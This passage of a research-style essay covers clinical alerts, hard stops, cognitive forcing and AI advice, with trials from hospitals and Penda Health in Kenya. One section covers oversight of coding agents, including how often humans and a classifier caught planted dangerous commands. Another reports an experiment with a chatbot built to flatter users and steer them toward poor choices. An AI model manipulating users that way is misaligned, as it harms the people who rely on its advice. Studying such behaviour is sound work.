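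One randomized trial tested a warning against combining an antibiotic with another drug. Nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly trainee doctors, were split into two groups. In one group, clinicians who tried to prescribe either drug to a patient already taking the other saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To go ahead, they had to phone the pharmacy or state on the screen that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, a reason they gave only seven times. In the other group, orders went through as usual, and a pharmacist phoned to point out the risk.

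The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group that would have triggered an alert. The ethics board had been so confident in the block that it first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half of the clinicians.

The same board later ended the trial early because the block had interfered with the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one and three days for warfarin. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

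If clinicians would have dropped 13.5% of the blocked orders anyway, the block stopped about 85 extra orders, or roughly 21 for each of the four patients whose treatment it disrupted. Those four were about 8% of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the block. Both figures are very rough because they rest on only four cases. The researchers didn't establish how many bleeds the block prevented, so the trial can't show whether the block did more good than harm. It does show that a clinician who meets a block may not find another way to get a patient a needed drug.

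Other hard stops have done better. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies of hard stops. TechTarget reports that 11 of the 15 studies that measured how clinicians delivered care found an improvement, as did half of the studies that measured patients' health. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends using hard stops "extremely judiciously", for cases such as a pregnant woman being prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

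A hard stop needs a rule that is right for nearly every patient, and small details can make the rule wrong. One hospital in Mrazek and colleagues' review let doctors order a repeat of a genetic test only by phone, then found that 82% of the repeat orders were justified because the first test had failed to produce a result. Iowa avoided this problem because its warning appeared only if the earlier test had a result on record.

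The Iowa hospital used hard stops for 170 tests, many of them expensive, that it sent to outside laboratories. To order one, doctors needed approval from a specialist, usually a pathologist. Orders for these tests fell by 23%, saving about $600,000 a year, and the specialists refused 60% of requests. This strongly suggests that doctors had been ordering many of these tests without good reason. But the hospital didn't count the doctors who gave up when they saw that they needed approval, and some of their patients may have needed the test.

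### A required answer or a pre-ticked order

Hospitals also use hard stops to encourage treatment, by keeping a doctor from finishing until she answers a question. The University of California, San Francisco wanted more hospital patients to receive anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, so that they would need fewer opioids. *A behavioral intervention to promote use of multimodal pain medication* (Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial there with 1,200 clinicians. Half of them couldn't complete a patient's admission orders until they either ordered one of these drugs or clicked to confirm that the patient had a medical reason not to take one. The others saw the same options but could skip them.

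Requiring an answer made no difference. Clinicians in both groups ordered the drugs for 22% of patients across 20,085 admissions, and the hospital then removed the extra click.

These figures also suggest that many clinicians clicked whatever let them continue. They ordered the drugs for only 22% of patients, so they must have confirmed a medical reason against them for most of the other 78%. But only 26% of the patients in that group had such a reason on record. The researchers searched for just a few conditions, such as kidney disease and past bleeding, while the screen also warned about others, including heart failure. So some of the confirmations without a matching record were probably correct, but it's hard to believe that all of them were.

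In *Optimizing Uptake of Multimodal Pain Management After Surgery*, Bongiovanni, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) compared a required answer with a pre-ticked order among surgical patients. Clinicians ordered the drugs for 47% of patients when the box was pre-ticked, which took less effort, and for 37% when they had to answer.

The randomized comparison matters because ordering was rising anyway. Clinicians who were required to answer ordered the drugs for 25% of surgical patients in the first trial and 37% in the second. A hospital that had simply switched from the required answer to the tick would have seen ordering rise from 25% to 47% and attributed all 22 points to the tick, when its real effect was 10 points.

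The pre-ticked order didn't achieve the hospital's larger aim. In that group, 60% of patients went home with an opioid prescription, compared with 51% in the other group. The paper doesn't explain this difference, but it suggests that getting doctors to add one painkiller won't necessarily lead them to leave out another.

### How prompts lose their effect

Clinicians who see too many warnings start to dismiss them without reading, which researchers call *alert fatigue*. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways this could happen. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too much work and too many uninformative warnings to pick out the useful ones, or they may become desensitized by seeing the same warning repeatedly. Overload should ease as soon as the hospital removes the uninformative warnings, but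 a habit of dismissing warnings could last longer.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians override a median of 87% of drug interaction warnings. At one medical center it describes, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were clinically insignificant and about four mattered. If each alert takes 10 seconds to read properly, a doctor would need 8 minutes per admission to find those four. The center withdrew the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%. If it kept the four important ones, finding them would take 2 minutes.

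Every false alarm also gives the doctor evidence that the next warning won't matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* points out that overriding can then become a habit, extending even to the rare warning that could prevent harm. Poor timing can lead to overrides too. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing a reminder about resuscitation decisions because it appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else.

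Some warnings keep working over time. The effect of the scan warnings in Wisconsin was about the same in all four quarters of the year, and clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of the painkiller warnings each year from 2020 to 2024. Both kinds of warning were fairly rare and specific to the patient.

The warfarin block worked best in the first three months and then became steadily less effective. This decline is harder to explain, because the 55 clinicians who triggered the block saw an average of only three or four alerts each, which seems too few to make anyone stop reading them. Clinicians may have told each other how to get past the block, or they may already have been tired of the hospital's other alerts. With so few cases, some of the decline could also be chance.

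### Approval prompts in coding agents

Programmers who use AI coding agents face a similar stream of prompts. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, can write and run software on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the standard setting asked for approval before the agent ran a command or changed a file, and that users eventually stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

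The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of over-reliance. A permission prompt may appear for an ordinary command, so most of the approvals were probably correct. Users overrode Iowa's duplicate warnings at a similar rate, more than 95%, but those warnings appeared because the hospital's software had found a possible problem.

A better test is to plant dangerous commands and count how many people block. According to Hyrax, a software vendor that summarized Anthropic's research, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with fatigue, though testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files.

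Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, and infers that users read plans carefully. They may, but users can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want. A plan also gives them much more to disagree with than a single command does.

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users about most commands. In auto mode, now the default on several plans, an automatic classifier tries to block dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change, since it also lets the agent work longer without interruption, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is very large.

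The Iowa hospital made a similar choice when it replaced its duplicate-test warning with automatic cancellation, but its rule was simpler because a duplicate test is easier to define than a dangerous command. The classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and in auto mode a user may get no prompt that would let her catch them.

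## Getting people to judge before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* makes a doctor think about a decision before she can accept the software's suggestion, whereas a warning or a hard stop interrupts her after she has chosen an order. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors reconsider a diagnosis that came to mind quickly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two main groups: those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves, such as cognitive forcing, and those that explain the AI so that people can tell when to trust it.

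### Five forcing designs

Suppose software has prepared a list of three blood tests for a patient. A designer could get the doctor to think about them in several ways:

- She enters the tests she wants. The software then shows its list, and she can change her order.
- She opens the order screen, but the list appears only after 30 seconds.
- The list stays hidden until she clicks a button to ask for it.
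- The software shows only part of its answer, such as the problem it wants to investigate, and she works out the rest.
- The software shows the whole list, but she can't sign until she has said why one of the tests might be wrong.

Only deciding before she sees the AI's list makes a doctor commit to an answer of her own. She can spend a 30-second wait reading her email, and if she has to ask for the list, she can ask immediately. In the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues described earlier, people had to ask for the AI's answers and still relied on them far too much.

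### Plates of food and a faulty AI

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing to research on AI advice. They tested the first three designs with 199 people recruited online. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested both the ingredient and the replacement. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another.

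The AI always explained its suggestion by estimating how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking. Some people also answered without AI.

| | No AI | AI, ordinary designs | AI, forcing designs |
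|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, from 64% to 48%. On the questions the AI got wrong, it recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy lost to bad advice, but people who had no AI still did much better. Forcing made no clear difference to accuracy across all questions, apparently because people lost about as much on the AI's good suggestions as they gained on its bad ones.

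The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

The evidence is weak for the finding, often cited from Buçinca and colleagues, that people liked the most effective designs least. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 on average and the ordinary designs 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The finding rests mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong. That could also happen if suspicious people check more, whichever design they use.

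#### Who benefits

The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

On ingredient choice alone, however, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. So forcing seems to have helped almost everyone notice that something was wrong, but mainly helped people who like thinking find the best answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites similar evidence for a design in which the AI gives an explanation but no recommendation. People high in need for cognition benefited more from that design too.

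### Later trials

Research since 2021 has given forcing less consistent support. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested it on writing. In their study, 214 people each reviewed five AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants judged whether the draft was ready, answered questions about the plan, judged the draft again and wrote feedback.

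One group picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed when proposing it. Another picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People accepted faulty drafts least often when they had to identify assumptions and most often when they had to imagine a step failing. Only these two groups clearly differed in over-reliance. Neither did clearly better than the group without questions, so the results don't establish that asking about assumptions reduces over-reliance. Everyone also had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for doing it well, so even the group without questions had a reason to look for errors. This may have hidden some of the questions' benefit.

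A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. The group that identified assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but after adjustment its odds of giving accurate feedback were 55% lower than those of the group with no questions. The adjustment reversed the ranking of all four groups, and it also reversed the raw finding that people were more accurate on sound drafts than on faulty ones. This is possibly because right and wrong answers were coded the wrong way round. If so, identifying assumptions worked better than the raw comparison suggests, but if the analysis is correct, it made feedback less accurate.

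People also misjudged which questions helped them. They rated the two sets together as more helpful than either set alone, although answering both didn't clearly reduce over-reliance.

#### Warnings without homework

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested whether forcing people to respond to a warning protects them from a chatbot that tries to manipulate them. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or steered them toward a poor choice, such as a lower-rated hotel. When a separate program detected manipulation in the conversation, it showed some people a warning. Others saw the warning and had to reply to it in writing.

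Without any protection, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. The simple warning reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply, they followed 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from either of the other rates. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective, but it gives designers no reason to require one.

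Poonsiriwong and colleagues also report that Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs on 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. None of the designs reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations, and people low in need for cognition did particularly badly. A person can easily see whether there is rice on a plate, but may have no good way to tell whether the AI is right about a psychiatric patient, even after stopping to think.

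Changing the form of the advice worked better in a similar task. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), clinicians and members of the public read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Without AI, neither affected people's decisions. When a biased AI recommended what to do, people chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI flagged a feature of the case without recommending an action, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

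Flags protected people from bad advice because the flags had little influence on their decisions. Flags from a good AI might also have little influence, so this design could lead to under-reliance.

#### Showing part of the answer

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

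According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people over-relied on wrong suggestions less with partial explanations than with none, and even less with full ones. This agrees with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which an incomplete explanation did better than none but worse than the version that made mistakes most obvious. When people can check an answer by looking at it, hiding part of it mostly makes checking harder. Partial explanations may be more useful where the full explanation is long or sounds convincing even when it is wrong, but these experiments didn't test that.

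### Why explanations often fail

In theory, an explanation lets a doctor see that the AI's reasoning is flawed and reject its advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *JAMA* in 2023 by giving clinicians AI advice about fictitious patients. Biased advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with an explanation, which highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the AI, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The explanations reduced the loss by about a fifth, a difference that could have been due to chance.

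One reason is that many explanations, like the written directions in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, don't make the AI's answer much easier to check. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows a doctor which area the AI relied on, but she still has to read the X-ray to decide whether the patch is pneumonia.

People may also treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without examining the explanation itself. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people form a general view of whether to trust an AI and rarely analyze each suggestion. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. This is a particular problem with language models because they can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer.

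An explanation can also be accurate but address the wrong question. In the food experiment, the AI's estimates of carbohydrate and flavor could be good for the ingredient it had chosen, but it had overlooked another ingredient. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, so a careful person could have noticed that one was missing, such as the bread. But omissions are hard to spot, as with the questions missing from AI-drafted messages.

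The 2025 results from de Jong and colleagues show that explanations can reduce over-reliance. But their tasks, like the mazes, had answers people could check themselves, which is seldom true of an order for a blood test.

### Who answers first

Having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion is meant to keep them from anchoring on it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after making an initial decision themselves.

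But deciding first doesn't guarantee that people will judge the AI's suggestions well. The health workers in the Nigerian study described earlier also wrote their own plans first, and still hardly distinguished good test suggestions from poor ones. Having their own answer gives people something to compare with the AI's, but it doesn't help them much in judging which is better.

The first answer may also become less independent over time. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified medical images with the help of a biased AI, then repeated its errors when they worked without it. A doctor who has seen the software's list after every visit for a year may start to enter the same tests before the list appears.

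Warning people in advance about AI error might make them less likely to pick up an AI's bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports this effect in a simulated diagnosis task. However, in the chatbot experiment, briefing people about manipulation beforehand didn't clearly reduce how often they followed the chatbot's recommendations.

When doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer, the hospital also gets a record of what they would have done alone. Without a separate experiment, it could use that record to calculate how often doctors switch to the AI's answer.

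The order can also affect who gets blamed. In a 2026 study, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had used AI to read a scan. Almost 75% faulted the radiologist for reading the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. This gives radiologists a self-interested reason to read scans before seeing the AI's result and to record that they did, although a second reading would be far from a complete defense. The study measured blame, so it doesn't show that reading a scan twice catches more disease.

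### What forcing costs

Forcing people to judge first takes time. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and waits 30 seconds for each patient's list of suggested tests, she waits 10 minutes a day. This may be acceptable if she spends the time thinking about her patients, but the software can't make her do that.

Some designs take so long that using the AI no longer saves time. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs on their own, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six chatbots that were deliberately harder to use. One required prompts of at least 20 words, and another hid its answer unless the user held down four keys at once. People took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot. They took longer with each of the other six, and on average writing the paragraph on their own was faster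 than using those six.

The extra work did have benefits. All six designs made people feel more strongly that the writing was their own, and most helped them remember it. People recalled 38% of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot, about 78% with a chatbot that replied only with questions, and 88% after writing alone. Chen and Gero didn't measure whether people accepted fewer wrong answers, so better memory is at most an indirect sign of better judgment.

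People also found ways around the obstacles. One met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A doctor who has to say why a suggested test might be wrong could also type "n/a" every time. The chatbot that asked people to draft their own answer first caused the smallest increase in frustration, which favors deciding first, but it was the only design that didn't improve recall.

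Annoyance matters most when people can choose another product. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate being forced to think harder better than consumers, who usually abandon software that does this. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Drag or Traction* that the people who most need forcing may be the least willing to accept it. They gave six designers an AI that delayed its ideas, hid every second word or answered in metaphors. One designer enjoyed this as a game, but another, who had copied the ordinary AI's ideas word for word, called it "just annoying". Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but if a hospital made forcing optional, some of the doctors who trust the AI most would probably turn it off.

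#### Rejecting good advice

Forcing can also make people reject suggestions that were right. Its overall effect on accuracy is

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

where *p* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, *g* is how much forcing improves accuracy on those, and *h* is how much it reduces accuracy on the rest.

In the food experiment, *p* was 25% and *g* was 19 percentage points. Buçinca and colleagues don't report *h*, but their overall figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing, so *h* was about 5 points. The net effect is 0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5 = 1 point, which matches the tiny difference in overall accuracy.

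If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and *g* and *h* stayed the same, forcing would reduce accuracy by almost 4 points. The break-even point is an error rate of about 21%. These figures are rough, because a small change in the averages would change *h* a lot, and people might treat a more accurate AI differently. Even so, as the AI improves, there are fewer errors for forcing to prevent and more good suggestions for it to interfere with.

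This calculation also counts every mistake equally. At an error rate of 5%, forcing would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong suggestion did more than about five times as much harm as losing a right one. That could easily be true of a dangerous drug. It is less likely for a cheap blood test, where missing a needed test is often worse than ordering an unnecessary one.

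## Which suggestions are shown, and who decides

Designers can also prevent over-reliance by not showing a suggestion. If a doctor never sees a suggestion for an unnecessary test, she can't accept it and doesn't lose time rejecting it. But she might have needed a suggestion that was hidden, so someone has to decide which ones are worth showing.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Software should show a suggestion when its expected benefit exceeds the cost of the person's attention plus the expected harm from accepting it wrongly:

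(1 − *p*) × *B* > *c* + *p* × *a* × *L*

As in the earlier rule for checking, *p* is the chance that the suggestion is wrong and *L* is the loss if the person acts on a wrong one. *B* is the average benefit of showing a right suggestion, *c* is the effort of reading a suggestion, and *a* is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. *B* is an average because a right suggestion doesn't help a doctor who ignores it or would have placed the order anyway.

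Suppose showing a correct suggestion saves a doctor 3 minutes on average, reading any suggestion takes half a minute, and accepting a wrong one wastes 20 minutes. Suppose also that doctors accept half of the wrong ones. If 10% of suggestions are wrong, the expected time saved per suggestion is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 minutes and the expected time lost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1.5 minutes, so the software should show them. If 30% are wrong, the time saved falls to 2.1 minutes and the time lost rises to 3.5, so the software should hide them. The two are equal when about 19% of suggestions are wrong.

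The break-even error rate depends on the doctors as well as the software. If they accepted 80% of the wrong suggestions instead of half, it would fall to about 13%. The same suggestions could be worth showing in one hospital but not in another where doctors check less.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a rule for when LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scanned a user's email for meetings to schedule, should act. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

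Asking first annoys people less than creating an appointment they don't want, but it is slower than creating one they do. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, creating the appointment saves 9 seconds if the user wants it and wastes 3 if not, while asking saves 7 seconds if the user wants it and wastes 1 if not. The program should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 12.5%, ask when it is between 12.5% and 50%, and create the appointment when it is above 50%.

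Horvitz points out that these thresholds should change with the situation. An unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher. It should be lower when the user is in a hurry, because a failure to help then does more harm. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with a long message, because people wanted time to read it first. Users could set the thresholds themselves.

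LookOut estimated the probability that the user *wanted* an appointment. For meetings, that is nearly the same as the probability that an appointment is a good idea. But a doctor may want a test that the patient doesn't need, so software that perfectly predicted what the doctor wanted could still encourage over-testing.

### Learning from what people accept

Programming assistants face the same decision every few seconds. GitHub Copilot, in the version that Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, displayed suggested code in gray whenever the programmer paused. By their calculation, a suggestion saves time only if the chance that the programmer will accept it is above

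(reading time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

where writing time is how long the programmer needs to write the code alone, and editing time is how long it takes to fix an accepted suggestion. If reading takes 5 seconds, waiting 1, writing 40 and editing 10, the threshold is 6/30, or 20%.

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't predict these times well, so they predicted only whether the programmer would accept a suggestion. They used two weeks of records from 535 Copilot users at Microsoft. On past data, their method could have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

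Programmers accepted 225 of every 1,000 suggestions in the test data. The method would have hidden 529 of the 1,000, including about 46 that programmers accepted, or a fifth of all the accepted ones. A more cautious setting would have hidden 253, including only about 13 that programmers accepted. GitHub has since built a minimal version of the method into Copilot.

Programmers can also reject a suggestion because it appears at a bad time. In an earlier study of 21 programmers, the same researchers recorded what each person was doing when a suggestion appeared, such as thinking about the code or checking a suggestion. Their predictions of whether a programmer would accept a suggestion were right 84% of the time with this information and 62% without it.

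The formula ignores the harm done when a programmer accepts bad code, which is also why acceptance is a poor target for choosing suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues tested what would happen if software picked whichever suggestion people were most likely to accept. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used a model to choose how much of each solution to show. When the model was given a line or more of the solution, the suggestion it scored highest was in the first fifth of the code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single word or symbol, which is easy to accept because it contains little that could be wrong.

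This target could do more damage in medicine. If doctors routinely sign orders for an unnecessary test, software that learns from which suggestions they accept would count those orders as successes and keep suggesting the test.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested these choices on real patients. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's software, AI Consult, which reviews the clinician's decisions and points out possible mistakes.

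In the first version, from 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs by itself whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A language model, GPT-4o, reads what the clinician has entered and returns one of three colors:

- Green is a checkmark that means the model found no concerns.
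- Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision as it is.

Before Penda added the green checkmark, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

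Penda set the thresholds by giving the model written definitions and examples of each color, not by calculating probabilities. In early tests, the model showed too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their record-keeping too much to act on all of them, so Penda relaxed that threshold. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still triggered a red alert because many later decisions depend on them.

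#### How Penda raised uptake

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda randomly selected about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics to receive AI Consult. The study covered 39,849 visits. The software also ran for the other clinicians but hid its alerts, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received and what they did without seeing them.

At first the alerts made little difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, although only one group could see the alerts. This was partly because the software had become slow, so Penda cut its average response time to under three seconds. Penda also discussed cases where an alert had helped, appointed an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians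 who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest.

Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult, before and after Penda began this campaign in March.

| Type of error | First month | After the campaign began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
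| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could have been due to chance. Penda was still fixing the software that month, so the campaign may not be the only reason for the later improvement. But the alerts clearly helped little while clinicians were ignoring them.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Reviewers found one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits, which works out to roughly 48 minutes of extra visit time per treatment error avoided, though AI Consult also prevented other kinds of error in that time.

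Some of the gain may reflect longer notes rather than better care, because the reviewers saw only the records and clinicians with AI Consult wrote more. Patients didn't clearly do better. About a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group were still unwell, compared with 4.3% in the other group. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyze it.

Ranking clinicians by their unresolved alerts may also encourage them to follow the AI's suggestion even when it is wrong, because that is the easiest way to clear an alert. How much this matters depends on how well the colors match real mistakes. Korom and colleagues compared the final color for each decision with the reviewers' verdict.

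| Final color | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colors were a useful guide to errors in diagnosis and treatment but showed no clear relationship with errors in choosing tests, so pressing clinicians to clear red alerts about tests was unlikely to improve their testing. The reviewers also found treatment errors in a third of the visits marked green, and a clinician who takes the checkmark as approval could miss them. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so some of these errors are matters of opinion.

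#### The randomized trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether AI Consult helped patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

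Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other.

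The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

As in the earlier study, reviewers preferred the AI group's records. The AI group's treatment plans had 71% higher odds of a better rating. But clinicians in the two groups did not clearly differ in how they prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the AI. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

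The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same chain of clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before. If they had learned from it, the groups would have been more alike than the researchers intended. The researchers added no incentives to follow the advice, so the trial measured the effect of AI Consult when nobody was pushing clinicians to use it.

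#### Good advice that clinicians didn't follow

A panel of experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%.

Clinicians ignored 232 alerts in total. The panel didn't rate the advice as appropriate in 82 of the 1,000 cases, so even if clinicians ignored all 82 of those alerts, they also ignored at least 150 appropriate ones. This points to under-reliance. The panel judged clinicians' decisions to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

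The figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. An alert can recommend several actions, and a clinician who took the most important one might count as only partly following it. The panel also relied on records and didn't meet the patients. In a survey during the earlier study, clinicians asked for advice that took account of which drugs were available locally. One complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

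These results are consistent with the experiments in which doctors followed bad advice. Researchers planted errors in those experiments, while AI Consult's red alerts were nearly always sound. The overall rates don't show what clinicians did with the 42 alerts that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians may have been ignoring good alerts and following bad ones.

In the display rule, *B* is the average benefit of showing a correct suggestion, and it falls when users ignore good advice. Hiding more alerts at Penda wouldn't have helped much, because most of the red ones were already worth reading. Coaching and feedback did more to get clinicians to act on them.

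### Telling the AI to propose less

When an AI suggests too much, telling it to suggest less may not be enough. Aran and colleagues found that AI care plans cost about three times as much as doctors' plans. TechTarget reports that they also instructed the models to be cost-conscious, or even extremely unwilling to spend money, which reduced the cost of the plans but didn't remove the excess.

The researchers compare the models' behavior to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The models may have learned this behavior from notes and textbooks written by people who feared lawsuits or wanted to be complete.

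An instruction to spend less also doesn't specify which tests to leave out. A model following it could omit useful care that doctors had missed, along with the waste. In the Nigerian study, the AI's advice added tests of doubtful value despite instructions to avoid excessive testing.

Penda gave the model examples of what did and didn't deserve a red alert, and stopped it from asking for tests the clinics couldn't perform. This is more specific than a single sentence about cost, but it takes much more work, and someone has to repeat it for each setting.

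Aran and colleagues conclude that, for now, the clinician who has seen the patient must decide what to order. They warn that without her, all of the extra care could be ordered.

### Orders that nobody has to sign

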